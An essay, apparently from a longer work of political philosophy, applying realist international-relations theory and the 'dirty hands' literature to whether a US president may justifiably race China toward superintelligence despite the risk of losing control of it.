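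Supporters of racing could quote Niebuhr's later view, cited by Wolfers (1952) in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, that no imperilled nation is "morally able to dispense with weapons which might insure its survival". On this view a leader has a duty to arm, and one who refuses for the sake of a clean conscience does wrong. But the duty depends on whether the nation is in peril and whether the weapon would help it survive. If superintelligence, unlike a bomber, might turn on the country that built it, it could destroy that country as well as protect it, and Niebuhr's sentence does not address that case.

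### Morgenthau on what a state may not sacrifice

Lebow's *The Tragic Vision of Politics* calls Hans Morgenthau, a German-born lawyer who fled the Nazis and taught in Chicago, the intellectual father of postwar realism. Morgenthau had a reputation for ignoring morality, and he complained that anyone who questions the moral pretensions of the national interest is suspected of doing so.

Morgenthau's textbook *Politics Among Nations* first appeared in 1948. The later edition (Morgenthau, 1978) lists six principles of realism, and the fourth contains his account of a leader's duty. He argues that an individual may say "let justice be done, even if the world perish" and die for a principle, but that a state has no right to say this on behalf of the people in its care. Under the fourth principle, as The National Interest's *Trump Can Learn From Morgenthau's 6 Principles of Political Realism* explains,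 moral principles also do not apply to states in their abstract, universal form. Morgenthau held that leaders have to apply them with prudence, by which he meant weighing the consequences of the alternatives.

Morgenthau's principle that a leader has no right to sacrifice the people in his care to justice rules out some kinds of restraint. If stopping alone would let China subjugate the United States, a president could not do it to set a moral example, because he would be giving up other people's freedom and not just his own. The principle also rules out changing the old saying to "let us win, even if the world perish", because a leader who acted on that would be sacrificing his people to national greatness. Since every serious defence policy carries some risk of disaster, the principle cannot forbid all risk, and a leader has to use prudence to judge which risks are worth taking.

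Morgenthau meant the idea of national interest to restrain leaders as well as guide them. Zambernardi argues that Morgenthau designed it to encourage prudence and was particularly concerned with the limits of power. In 1951, Morgenthau wrote that America's interests were to be the predominant power in its own hemisphere and to maintain a balance of power in Europe and Asia. A balance in Asia would require enough AI to stop China from dominating the region, but not a lead big enough to dominate China. Morgenthau was also willing to tell a president that a contest was not worth it, as he did over the Vietnam War.

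Hoffmann doubted that the national interest was enough to guide a statesman. He argued that what a country counts as its interest depends partly on its values. Morgenthau believed that leaders who understood their interests correctly would be moderate, but Hoffmann thought this belief suited an age when statesmen could ignore nationalist passions. The Trump administration's legislative framework of March 2026 refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". Morgenthau could call that strategy imprudent, but its supporters would say that they too were serving the national interest. To show that they were wrong, he would have to argue about the consequences of racing, as any other critic would.

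### Wolfers on how much necessity requires

Wolfers argued in 1949 that an appeal to "necessity" should not settle these arguments, though it usually does. A leader who says that danger made a war necessary has already decided that some extra security was worth the deaths, and others may ask whether he was right. Wolfers asked leaders to make the best moral choice that circumstances allowed, and rejected the perfectionist demand that they avoid all wrongdoing. A leader has fewer decent options when his country is under greater threat, so a leader under little threat has fewer excuses.

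Three years later he applied this to national security. He wrote that nobody could reasonably claim Canada was in as much danger as Iran or Yugoslavia. He also thought that survival had "only exceptionally been at stake" for major powers. When they felt compelled to seek more security, it was often because they also wanted to keep their rank, possessions and privileges. The United States has a large nuclear arsenal, and its president says it leads in AI. If it came second to China, it would lose rank and money, but its survival would be threatened only if China's AI were powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed country. Anyone who says that racing is necessary has to defend that forecast.

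Wolfers suspected that countries overreact to danger when they have recently suffered an attack, or when they find themselves exposed after a long period of safety. He gave the United States as an example of the second case. A country used to being ahead in technology might similarly mistake the loss of its lead for a threat to its existence.

He gave several reasons why even a country in real danger should not seek as much security as it could get. Each increase in security requires a greater sacrifice of other values, and at some point the gain is no longer worth it. Complete security would require ruling the world, and the country would then fear threats from within. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a government that controls superintelligence is a modern version of this last point.

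Seeking too much security can also be self-defeating. Wolfers took this point from the political scientist John Herz, who called it the "security dilemma". When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and the first country ends up no safer. Wolfers quotes Jeremy Bentham on the result: "each makes haste to begin for fear of being forestalled." AI is an especially bad case because the same model can find software weaknesses either to repair them or to exploit them.

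What a leader should do depends on the rival. Wolfers imagined a scale running from states that will attack whenever they can succeed to states that will never attack. Only strength works against the first kind, while building up strength against the second kind creates a new danger. A leader can never be certain where a rival stands, and Wolfers did not blame statesmen for leaning towards suspicion. He put the Soviet Union at or very near the dangerous end. For the usual cases in between, he recommended gathering enough power to resist while reducing the rival's reasons to attack, although he admitted that the two efforts can interfere with each other. Applied to AI, this would mean staying strong enough that China could not coerce the United States, while taking China's own fears seriously. Tightening chip controls and negotiating about safety in the same month looks like such a policy,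 but Wolfers would have wanted to know whether the controls were undermining the negotiations.

### What the hydrogen bomb changed

The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union had its own within a few years. Some realists then drew a conclusion they had earlier associated with idealists.

Herz set it out in *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959). People had come to accept the territorial state, he argued, because it had a hard shell of borders, fortresses and armies that kept enemies out. Gunpowder had earlier made castles and walled towns useless, and people transferred their loyalty to the larger units that could still protect them. Bombers and nuclear missiles could now pass over any border. Morgenthau wrote much the same around 1960. Their argument goes roughly like this:

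1. A state's leaders owe its people protection, and this is the main reason people owe the state their loyalty.
2. No state can protect its people from an all-out thermonuclear attack by its own strength. More bombs allow it to destroy the attacker, but they do not stop the attack.
3. The danger will shrink only if the rival also accepts limits.
4. So a leader who serves the national interest must seek common control of these weapons.

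Someone who cared only about Americans would still have to accept the argument's conclusion if its first three steps were true. Hoffmann later summed up the change by saying that nuclear weapons had shown the failure of treating security as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses.

Neither man thought common control would be easy. Morgenthau came to favour putting nuclear weapons under an authority above the nation-state, but he doubted that people would obey a world government before they felt part of a world community. He looked to patient diplomacy to prepare the way. Herz wanted the superpowers to begin by accommodating each other, and hoped that leaders would gradually come to see human survival as a shared interest.

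The third step fits poorly with what happened. The superpowers never gave their weapons to an international authority, and they did not fight a nuclear war. Deterrence seems to have protected people reasonably well, with help from treaties that limited some weapons and banned some tests. In 1968 Herz conceded that territorial states were proving more durable than he had expected. He and Morgenthau could still say that the world was lucky, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and one run of history cannot show how large the risk was.

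### Does the argument carry over to AI?

An AI version would replace the second step with the claim that no state can protect its people from loss of control by getting ahead of its rivals. That claim is less certain than the original. By the late 1950s, anyone who had read about the tests knew what hydrogen bombs would do to a city, though not whether anyone would use them. People still disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence, whether it would escape control and how much damage it would do if it did.

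Uncertainty weakens the argument but does not defeat it. For Morgenthau, a prudent leader weighs possible consequences without waiting for proof. If he thinks there is a one in five chance that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, he has to plan for that case, as governments planned for a nuclear war they hoped would never happen.

Another difference is the larger expected gain. The winner of a nuclear war would inherit ruins, while the winner of an AI race might get new medicines and enormous wealth. But nuclear fission also promised great benefits. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that the first atomic bomb came about five years after physicists explained fission, but the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. The world now has about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors. The comparison is a little unfair, since AI is already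 in everyday use, but it is a reason not to assume the peaceful benefits will come. A realist should also be careful about weighing wealth against survival. Morgenthau gave leaders a duty to keep the nation alive, and he did not say that they could risk its survival to make it richer.

The military gain matters most to this argument. No number of hydrogen bombs could give a country back its "hard shell", the protection that Herz thought states had lost for good, but Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might. If he is right, the second step would fail for the winner of the race, but only if the winner could control the system. A leader who relies on this therefore has to be confident of that control, which is in doubt.

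The AI race also differs from the nuclear arms race in a way that favours restraint. An American president in 1960 could do little about Soviet missiles except deter them. Part of the danger from AI comes from American laboratories, and a president today can reduce that part without anyone else's agreement, though this achieves little if China would probably cause the same catastrophe.

So the nuclear argument applies only partly to AI. It gives a leader who takes loss of control seriously a strong reason, based on national interest, to seek common limits with China. It does not show that he must accept any particular treaty, or that he should stop if China refuses one, because a Chinese victory might also threaten his people's survival.

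### Acting before the evidence is in

In the early 1960s, Henry Kissinger, who later became US secretary of state, described what he called the problem of conjecture. A leader who acts early against a danger has to rely on a guess. If he succeeds, the disaster never happens, and he can never prove that his effort was necessary. If he waits for evidence, he may be lucky, or he may learn the truth when it is too late to do much about it. Waiting takes less effort, so politicians are inclined to wait.

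Kissinger's example was Hitler's decision in 1936 to send troops into the Rhineland, which treaties required Germany to keep free of soldiers. If France had driven them out, Hitler might have fallen from power, and historians might still be arguing about whether he was a dangerous fanatic or a nationalist with limited aims. A few years later everyone knew he was a dangerous fanatic, and tens of millions of people died in the war he started.

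Supporters of racing could use this to argue that by the time America is certain that China wants to dominate it with superintelligence, China may already have superintelligence. If America stays ahead and nothing happens, critics will say that the race was a waste of money and needlessly dangerous.

Supporters of restraint can use it just as well. By the time everyone agrees that AI systems can permanently escape human control, one of them may have done so. If the United States and China slow down and nothing goes wrong, people will complain about the medicines that came late and call the warnings hysterical. Both groups want to act on a guess, and neither could prove afterward that its guess was right, even if its policy succeeded.

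A leader therefore cannot use the problem of conjecture to decide which danger to act against. Used carelessly, it can justify almost any policy, since there is always some disaster that the policy might have prevented. American officials defended the war in Vietnam partly by predicting what would happen to neighbouring countries if the United States did not fight.

A leader can still ask which mistake would be easier to correct. He could end an unnecessary pause, though he would not recover the lost time, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of control. This favours restraint unless self-improving AI would give a rival a permanent lead during the pause, in which case neither mistake might be correctable. Unlike French leaders in 1936, he can also get better evidence before he decides, by testing models, studying incidents and exploring what China would accept. Some evidence about dangerous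 systems may come only from building them, which is a reason to build slowly enough to learn from each one.

Even if the arguments for racing and for slowing down were equally good, politicians would find it easier to race. A president who races can point to new models, rising share prices and a place at the top of the rankings, while one who slows AI down has to ask voters to accept visible losses to avert a disaster they will never see. A conscientious leader should allow for this when he judges his own reasons.

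The RAND strategy of "riding out" the arrival of advanced AI can be read as one response to conjecture. Frelinger and Mueller think the main danger comes from the expectation that the first country to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and want the United States to keep as many long-term options open as it can. The preparations they recommend would help even a leader who misjudged China's intentions. But they would help much less against a superintelligence that nobody could resist, and a leader still has to guess about that danger.

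### Are states like people without a government?

Many realists compare countries to people living without government, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought this condition would be a war of everyone against everyone, in which nobody would be bound to keep rules that others were free to break. Prospect's *Power and morals* quotes his remark that when players cannot agree which suit is trumps, clubs are always trumps.

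Charles Beitz attacked the comparison in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that it works only if the world meets several conditions, and that the world does not meet them:

- States would have to be the only actors that matter. Alliances, companies and international bodies also have power.
- They would have to be roughly equal, in the way that even the weakest person can kill the strongest in his sleep. Most states cannot threaten a superpower.
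- They would have to be independent of one another. In reality they trade, and what happens inside one affects people in others.
- They would have to be unable to count on others to keep rules. Yet states keep most of their agreements most of the time, without a world police force.

AI fits Beitz's description fairly well on the first three points. Companies build the frontier models, most countries are not in the contest, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, depend on supply chains that cross borders. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, China controls 98% of the world's gallium and processes 90% of its rare earths, while Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have expertise in advanced chips that the United States cannot easily replace. On the last point, AI looks more like Hobbes's state of nature, because neither government has yet had to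 keep a promise about frontier AI that required a sacrifice.

A realist could reply that the comparison only has to fit the two rivals. The United States and China can each do the other terrible harm, and neither can rely on a judge. Their dependence on each other may not calm them either, because each can use it as a weapon, as China did by restricting exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute and the United States did with chips. This is a good explanation of why the two countries distrust each other, but a weaker excuse for not trying to agree. Even Hobbes held that people in a state of nature should seek peace as long as they have some hope of getting it.

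An essay published by the Carnegie Council describes thinkers who hold, by contrast, that states most need common rules when their religious or material differences are deep. These thinkers say that such rules, like those against aggression and wartime atrocities, bind states even when a state would gain by breaking them. A rule against building AI that nobody can control could bind states in the same way, but no such rule exists yet.

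Beitz had another objection, which the realist's reply does not answer. Hobbes let people in a state of nature do whatever they needed to survive, because each person's life matters to that person. A state has no life of its own in this sense and matters because of the people in it. Morgenthau could accept that, since he based a leader's duty on the people in the state's care. But the moral weight then comes from individual lives, which foreigners also have, so a realist who wants to disregard foreigners needs a reason other than the absence of a world government.

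### Present-day realists against an all-out race

Several current writers who reason from American interests advise against an all-out race, though they want very different things. In their CSIS paper, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for "restraint", by which they mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments, not limits on AI. They start from defensive realism, the theory that a secure state only endangers itself by seeking more power. They reason that because America has a strong nuclear deterrent, a gap between it and China matters only if it becomes large enough to threaten the American homeland. They therefore deny that China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat, and they prefer trade and diplomacy to punitive economic measures.

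At home, however, they want lighter regulation so that American companies can grow, and still think the United States should try to lead the world in AI. They mention the danger of a catastrophic arms race only briefly. A president who took their advice would fear China less but might still build frontier AI as fast as before. Their argument is useful mainly against the claim that China leaves America no choice but to race. If coming second would not endanger the country, a president cannot use national survival to excuse a risk of catastrophe.

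Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution and Kissinger's biographer, is much more alarmed. In his June 2026 paper he describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and the other between the superpowers, and thinks the second could lead to war. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China's leaders can see that America has models powerful enough to break into most computer systems, and they may fear an attack before they can catch up. Ferguson thinks they might act first by taking control of the sea around Taiwan, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports rather than by invading. Control of Taiwan could give them its chip factories. This is an example of Herz's security dilemma, and it means that a growing American lead could make Americans less safe even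 if no AI ever escaped control.

Ferguson also doubts that the United States has the resources for such a contest. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and its war with Iran used up munitions that will take many months to replace. He concludes that an uncontrolled arms race with anybody, and certainly with China, is against American interests. He wants the companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He argues that the American and Chinese governments should use their joint control of advanced AI to keep the most dangerous models from spreading, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb from the late 1960s.

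Ferguson's history raises a problem for the proposal, because the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up with the United States in the 1970s. He expects China to negotiate while it is behind, because being behind makes it vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable too, and it responded by building more missiles. China's leaders could do the same, particularly if an agreement would lock their country into second place. The United States would probably have to offer them something, such as better access to chips, and anything they thought worth having would reduce America's lead.

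## Would racing be a justified wrong done for the nation?

A president could admit that racing wrongs people in other countries and say that he must do it anyway, because his own country might not survive coming second. He would be accepting guilt and asking people to agree that he was right to accept it, not claiming that his office makes racing innocent or that he has no choice. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. They developed it from cases of bribery, torture and war, so applying it to AI means extending their arguments.

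### Two politicians who do wrong for good reasons

The phrase "dirty hands" comes from a Jean-Paul Sartre play in which a Communist leader says his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, answered that nobody can. He argued that a leader can do exactly the right thing, judged by its results, and still be guilty of a moral wrong.

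In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an important election only by making a corrupt deal with a local party boss over contracts to build schools. The candidate does not even want to consider it. Some people support him because they believe he would never make such a deal, and he suspects that his own ambition tempts him. Walzer thinks that those of us who cared enough about the election would hope the candidate made the deal, and that we would want him to have these scruples rather than see nothing wrong with it.

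In the other example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate and finds that terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he gives the order. Walzer thinks the politician has committed a moral crime and that feeling sad about it is not enough. He can show the rest of us that he is still a good man only by acknowledging his guilt.

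People who defend acts like these often offer both a justification and an excuse. A justification denies that the act was wrong, while an excuse admits that it was and explains why the person did it. Walzer finds both in Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind". Hamlet admits he is being cruel, says he can't help it, and expects kindness to come of it. A president who used this defence would have to say both that racing was the best policy available and that it wronged the people it endangered.

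Trump has not said that racing would be a justified wrong. By calling the warnings a hoax, he is claiming that he is doing nothing wrong. Vance came closer when he doubted that the country could stop even if the danger was real, but he did not say that continuing would wrong anybody.

### Does anything remain to feel guilty about?

In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, the philosopher Kai Nielsen (2007) argues that a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser one, and does nothing wrong by choosing it, according to C.A.J. Coady's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. The leader will probably feel guilty, but that doesn't mean he is guilty. On this view, if racing really were the lesser evil, a president who raced would have done nothing wrong.

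Walzer had already considered a similar argument from utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare. Some of them say that guilt is useful because people who feel it are slower to break good rules. Walzer replied that a leader who came to believe this would stop feeling guilty, since he would no longer think he had done anything wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants leaders to keep feeling guilty, but it does not prove that they are guilty.

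Others avoid the paradox by saying the leader should have refused. Igor Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, for example, that some theorists forbid all attacks on civilians in war, while others allow them in extreme situations. Coady also describes threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule applies only until the stakes are high enough. Someone who breaks the rule above the threshold has acted rightly, as Nielsen would say, though the threshold may be very high.

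Coady points out that in other professions, an emergency lets ordinary morality override the duties of the role. A counsellor at the University of California, for example, learned that a client planned to kill his former girlfriend, and broke confidentiality to tell the police. The client killed her anyway, and a court held that the counsellor should also have warned her or her family. A leader who says that his special duty to keep the community alive resolves the conflict is claiming the reverse, that his role can override the ordinary rule against killing innocent people. That would make politics a remarkable exception, which somebody would have to explain.

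Nielsen and Walzer disagree mainly about what a president should think of himself after racing, so their disagreement matters less to his decision than it seems to. Neither would let him race unless racing was better than the alternatives, and calling it a tragic necessity does not show that it is better.

That can still affect what he does next. In *Politics and Moral Character*, Bernard Williams asked what sort of politicians we need, given that the job sometimes involves morally disagreeable acts. He argued that only people who are reluctant to do such things when they are necessary have much chance of avoiding them when they are not. Nobody is simply disposed to get it right every time. Groups also develop habits about which objections their members can raise, and in some groups a moral objection would sound naive.

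A reluctant president who raced would keep asking whether he still had to. He would want to hear of any sign that China might accept limits, and he would be relieved if the intelligence agencies told him he had overestimated its programme. A president who enjoyed being ahead might find the same report unwelcome. If his advisers knew he thought the danger was a hoax, they might stop mentioning it, and he could go on racing long after the reasons to race had disappeared.

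Williams also thought that reluctance was the correct reaction, since the victims of a justified wrong can still fairly complain. He noticed that politicians are especially likely to create such victims, because they tend to multiply the size of a benefit by its probability. Political benefits can look enormous, so politicians may violate people's rights "for the sake of an outside chance". Williams was not writing about superintelligence, but its benefits could look larger than almost any others.

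### How could a leader pay for it?

If the guilt is real, the leader should answer for it, and Walzer compares three accounts of how. Machiavelli's hero does terrible things to found or reform a state, and if he succeeds he gets glory. Machiavelli never tells us what the hero thinks of himself. Weber's politician knows he is endangering his soul and suffers for it. But he alone decides how much suffering is enough, and politicians who say their decisions weigh heavily on them are sometimes hypocrites.

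Walzer prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes are Russian terrorists who kill and then willingly go to their own executions. He likes the play because it makes us ask what penalty would fit the crime, and so look closely at the crime itself, though he does not think leaders should die for their crimes. He compares the assassins to people who break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. But a state punishes people who break its laws, while hardly anyone punishes a leader who breaks moral rules for the sake of the state.

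If a race ended in human extinction, a president could not make amends in proportion to the harm, and nobody would be left to punish or forgive him. Any penalty would have to come earlier, for taking the risk. But if the race ended well, most people would probably want to honor him.

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought, as Walzer reads him, that a leader in this position has to wait for the outcome, which determines whether he was justified or committed a crime. Walzer disagreed because events have many causes, some accidental, so a good outcome cannot show that an earlier wrong was innocent. If Walzer is right, a president who wrongly gambled with other people's lives would still have dirty hands after winning. Walzer adds that a gambler's anxiety is "of no great moral interest" and does little to prevent terrible crimes.

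Coady mentions an objection to any penalty. Blaming the leader seems unfair if he truly had to do what he did, and citizens who wanted him to do it would be hypocritical to punish only him. A milder penalty would avoid some of this unfairness and hypocrisy. If a president had chosen to race, citizens could expect him to publish what he knew about the danger and defend his decision under oath, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

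### When is an emergency supreme?

The corrupt bargain suggests that politicians may dirty their hands fairly often. But according to Coady, Walzer later came to think that only a threat to the community's continued existence could justify dirtying their hands. He called such a threat a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill and examined in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

A supreme emergency is a danger that is both imminent and grave, meaning unusual and horrifying. The threat of losing territory or paying an indemnity would not be grave enough, however imminent it was. A horrifying danger that is still far away does not yet permit a leader to attack innocent people. Even in a supreme emergency, he may do so only if he has no other reasonable way to avert the danger.

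Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, applied this to Britain's bombing of German cities, which killed about 300,000 people, most of them civilians. After France fell in the summer of 1940, Britain could attack Germany only with bombers. These could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the crews who attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of them. The crews could hit a city but not reliably a factory. Walzer thought that a Nazi victory would have been an immeasurable evil, and that for about two years it seemed close. He concluded that Britain's leaders were morally permitted to bomb the cities during that time, although they were killing innocent people and ought to have admitted it.

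By the summer of 1942 the Soviet Union had badly weakened the German army, the United States had joined the war, and Churchill acknowledged that there were other ways to win. The raids went on until 1945, and most of their victims died after the emergency had passed. Their defenders now argued that bombing would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer rejected this because a quicker victory is not the same as avoiding a catastrophe.

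A less famous case fits the AI race better. Churchill first used the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop ships from carrying Swedish iron ore to Germany. He argued that small nations should not tie Britain's hands while it was fighting for their freedom. Walzer objected that the Norwegians had not attacked anyone and had a right to decide whether to join the war. He thought there was no supreme emergency yet and that Britain was looking for a quick victory. The British navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had learned of the British plans months earlier, invaded Norway the next day and kept its supply of ore for the rest of the war.

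### Would Chinese dominance be a supreme emergency?

The case that racing would be justified starts with Aschenbrenner's fear that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely. Nazi Germany was an ordinary human tyranny, and rivals or its own people might eventually have overthrown it. If China used superintelligence to rule Americans, it would destroy their freedom as a political community, one of the things Walzer thought a supreme emergency could threaten.

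Imminence is harder to show, since no Chinese superintelligence exists. A supporter of racing could answer that the test needs updating. In 1940 Britain could see the German army coming and still had time to act, but a country might get no such warning before self-improving AI gave its rival an insurmountable lead. On this view, imminence should depend on how soon the last chance to prevent the disaster will pass, which may be years before the disaster itself. This revision is reasonable, for the same reason that a doctor doesn't wait for a slow poison to take effect before giving an antidote that works only in the first hour.

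The doctor, however, knows that the patient has swallowed poison, while the danger from China depends on several forecasts all being right: that someone can build superintelligence soon, that China could build it first, that it would give China decisive power, and that China's leaders would use that power to enslave or destroy other nations. When Walzer called Nazism an ultimate threat, he relied on what the Nazis had already done. China's government has treated many of its own citizens brutally, but it has not tried to conquer the world, and if it built superintelligence first, it might settle for wealth and influence.

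Coady also thinks that Walzer conflates the survival of a people with the survival of its way of life. Foreign domination can take away freedoms that matter a great deal to people, yet many occupied communities have coped, and some have flourished. It is not obvious that a leader may kill innocent people to prevent foreign domination. Many supporters of racing would say he may, but they would need to explain why a stranger in Kenya should die to preserve American elections.

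The American position in 2026 looks more like Churchill's in 1939 than in 1940. Trump says the United States is ahead, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has found out whether the other would accept limits that require it to give something up. Walzer wrote that people feel uneasy about preventive war because they can rightly fight only when someone threatens them. A race to stop China from ever becoming a threat invites the same unease, though it is less violent than a war.

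Moving the imminence test to the last chance to act would also make it much easier to pass, because a government can nearly always say that its last chance is now. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, by Jeremy Waldron, raises the possibility that a country's enemies could use the idea too. China could make a fairly strong case, since its leaders face a rival that is ahead, restricts their supply of chips and has announced a strategy of "global AI dominance". If the tests allow the United States to race, they probably allow China to race as well, and each country would then be creating the emergency that excuses the other.

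Even a real supreme emergency might not justify racing. In a later essay that Coady quotes, Walzer called the end of a community's way of life a loss greater than any we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". He was writing about communities, not AI. But if human extinction is the greater loss, then a leader who is permitted to kill some innocent people to save his nation is not automatically permitted to risk everyone. He would have to show that the danger to the nation was much more likely than the danger to humanity, or that racing barely increased the danger to humanity.

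### How racing differs from torture and bombing

A politician who orders torture knows what he is doing and to whom. Walzer described Britain's decision to bomb German cities as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an immeasurable evil. The evil a leader risks by racing might also be immeasurable, and nobody can tell him how likely it is.

Judged by expected deaths, racing does not look like a smaller wrong than ordering an air raid, though a president might feel less guilty about it because the harm may never happen. Suppose that racing raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by five percentage points. That is about 400 million expected deaths, more than a thousand times the number of Germans who died in the raids. The comparison is not exact, because the most likely outcome would still be that racing killed nobody, and whether people can complain about a risk that never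 harmed them is a difficult question in the ethics of imposing risk.

About 17 million of those expected deaths would be American. This matters because a leader with dirty hands usually wrongs some people to protect others. The British bombed Germans to save Britain, and the bombing did not risk Britain's annihilation. A president who races endangers the people whose protection is supposed to justify the wrong he does. He can still argue that racing would make Americans safer overall, but he would have to show that the probabilities support this before he could appeal to necessity.

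Necessity is also harder to establish when the leader helped to create it. Coady considers a politician who inherits an unjust war and can't end it at once without abandoning innocent people. She may have to keep fighting for a while, but she also has a duty to change the circumstances that trapped her, for instance by replacing belligerent officials and rethinking alliances. If she doesn't try, he says, her appeal to necessity should be unconvincing.

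If a president raced only because China was racing, he would have a similar duty to try to end the race. He would have to seek a pact, fund research on how to verify one, and tell his own companies what they must do to be ready to stop. Outsiders could judge his sincerity fairly well by whether he did these things. If he called the race a terrible necessity but promised to block any global limits on AI, he would be helping to maintain the conditions that he said forced him to race.

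### Citizens and officials who share the guilt

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1987 that citizens of a democracy are partly to blame for wrongs their leaders do on their behalf. As Coady quotes him, a democratic politician acts "not only for us, but with our consent". By this argument, American voters who ask for victory over China and get a race that endangers the world would share the guilt.

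Coady doubts that voting implies so much consent. Electing a president does not authorise every method he might use to keep the country ahead, just as hiring someone to collect a debt does not authorise him to torture the debtor. Some voters also want to race even though they think it wrong, while others see nothing wrong with it or want to stop, so it would be strange to find them all guilty of the same thing. Coady thinks citizens who opposed a wrong may still have a duty to criticise it and help repair the damage, but having that duty is different from being to blame.

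Consent also requires information. Williams observed that a lawyer usually hides things from the other side, not from her client, but a politician who hides something always hides it from the electorate too. If officials hid the results of a frightening safety test to keep them from China, voters could not consent to the risk, and the president would bear more of the guilt himself.

Thompson also named the "problem of many hands" in government. Dozens of officials contribute to a policy, and each can say that somebody else made the real decision. He wanted to ask what each official had contributed, what she knew and whether she could have acted otherwise, rather than blame only the person at the top, or the government as a whole and no one in particular.

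The people who carry out an AI race would include officials who license chips, inspectors who pass a model after a hurried test, and many employees of private companies. Walzer's example of a firing squad applies to them. A few of the squad's rifles are sometimes loaded with blanks, so that each man can hope he did not fire a fatal shot. This is a kindness to a man who hates killing but believes the execution is right. A man who believes the prisoner is innocent should take no comfort from it, because he agreed to take part. Similarly, an inspector who thinks the race is wrong should take no comfort from telling herself that her signature made no difference.

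An official might stay in her post because she hopes to make the race a little safer. That can be a good reason, but Williams warned that the argument for working from within has kept uneasy people in terrible projects for remarkably long periods. Deciding beforehand what would make her resign would help, since the next compromise will usually look small. Blaming the institution, as Nagel pointed out, becomes less plausible as an official's power grows, so a president can shift very little of his guilt onto it.

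### The leader who gives up protection

A leader could also commit a justified wrong by holding back. Suppose a president has promised that no foreign power will be able to shut down the country's hospitals. He then agrees to limit AI systems that would have helped defend the hospitals, in exchange for a treaty that makes a worldwide catastrophe much less likely. Two years later, hackers in a hostile country break into several hospitals, and forty patients die. The treaty may still have been the right decision. But the patients' families relied on his promise, and it would be callous to tell them they have no complaint because the treaty reduced a greater risk.

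In the later essay that Coady quotes, Walzer says that no government can put "the life of the community and all its members at risk" while it has some way to avoid or reduce the risk, even an immoral one. Supporters of racing could cite this sentence against such a treaty, or against any president who let China catch up. But losing control of AI would also endanger the community and all its members, so the rule cannot mean that a president must always race.

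Morgenthau's principle would still forbid a president to give up so much that China could subjugate the country. The hospital case is far less extreme, and it resembles Walzer's original examples more closely than racing does. The president breaks a definite promise to particular people, for a reason he can explain to them. He could tell them beforehand what he was giving up and spend money to protect the hospitals in other ways. If the attack came anyway, he could compensate the families. Voters could also decide at an election that he should not have done it.

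## May a leader expose people in other countries to a risk of catastrophe?

An AI system that escaped human control in California could kill a woman in Nairobi as easily as an American, but only the American can vote against a president who she thinks has risked her life. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) uses a distinction from Thomas Nagel to work out what a leader who sets American AI strategy owes to each of them.

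Agent-relative reasons, such as a president's reason to protect his own citizens, can conflict with agent-neutral ones, such as everyone's reason to prevent suffering. Nagel thought that both kinds are legitimate and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them.

Cibralic argues that leaders face a tension over AI between their duty to protect their own citizens and their obligation to prevent grave harm to anyone, whatever that person's nationality. In her view, catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies a leader may consider at all, and he may favour his own citizens only when choosing among the strategies that remain.

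A builder works under a similar rule. She may choose the cheapest wall that won't fall on the neighbours, but she can't justify a weaker one by how much it saves her client. Cibralic's limit likewise applies however much Americans would gain. Without it, a president who merely weighed American gains against foreign losses could justify almost any danger to Kenyans if the gain were big enough.

### Why have a limit, and where would it go?

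One reason to treat catastrophe differently from other costs is that its risks don't average out. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Accidents are so common that chance evens out, and about 100 more people a year will die without the rule. A government that always picks the option with fewer expected deaths can therefore be fairly sure of saving lives over time. Hansson points out that chance doesn't even out in this way for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. If such a disaster happens, no later success makes up for it.

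It is harder to say how much risk a leader may impose. No leader could reduce the risk to zero, since even a worldwide pause leaves some chance that someone builds a dangerous system in secret. Decision theorists have long proposed rules that put avoiding the worst outcome first, a maxim that *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* sums up as "Live to fight another day". But the best-known of these rules, the precautionary principle, applies only in certain circumstances, and someone has to decide what those circumstances are.

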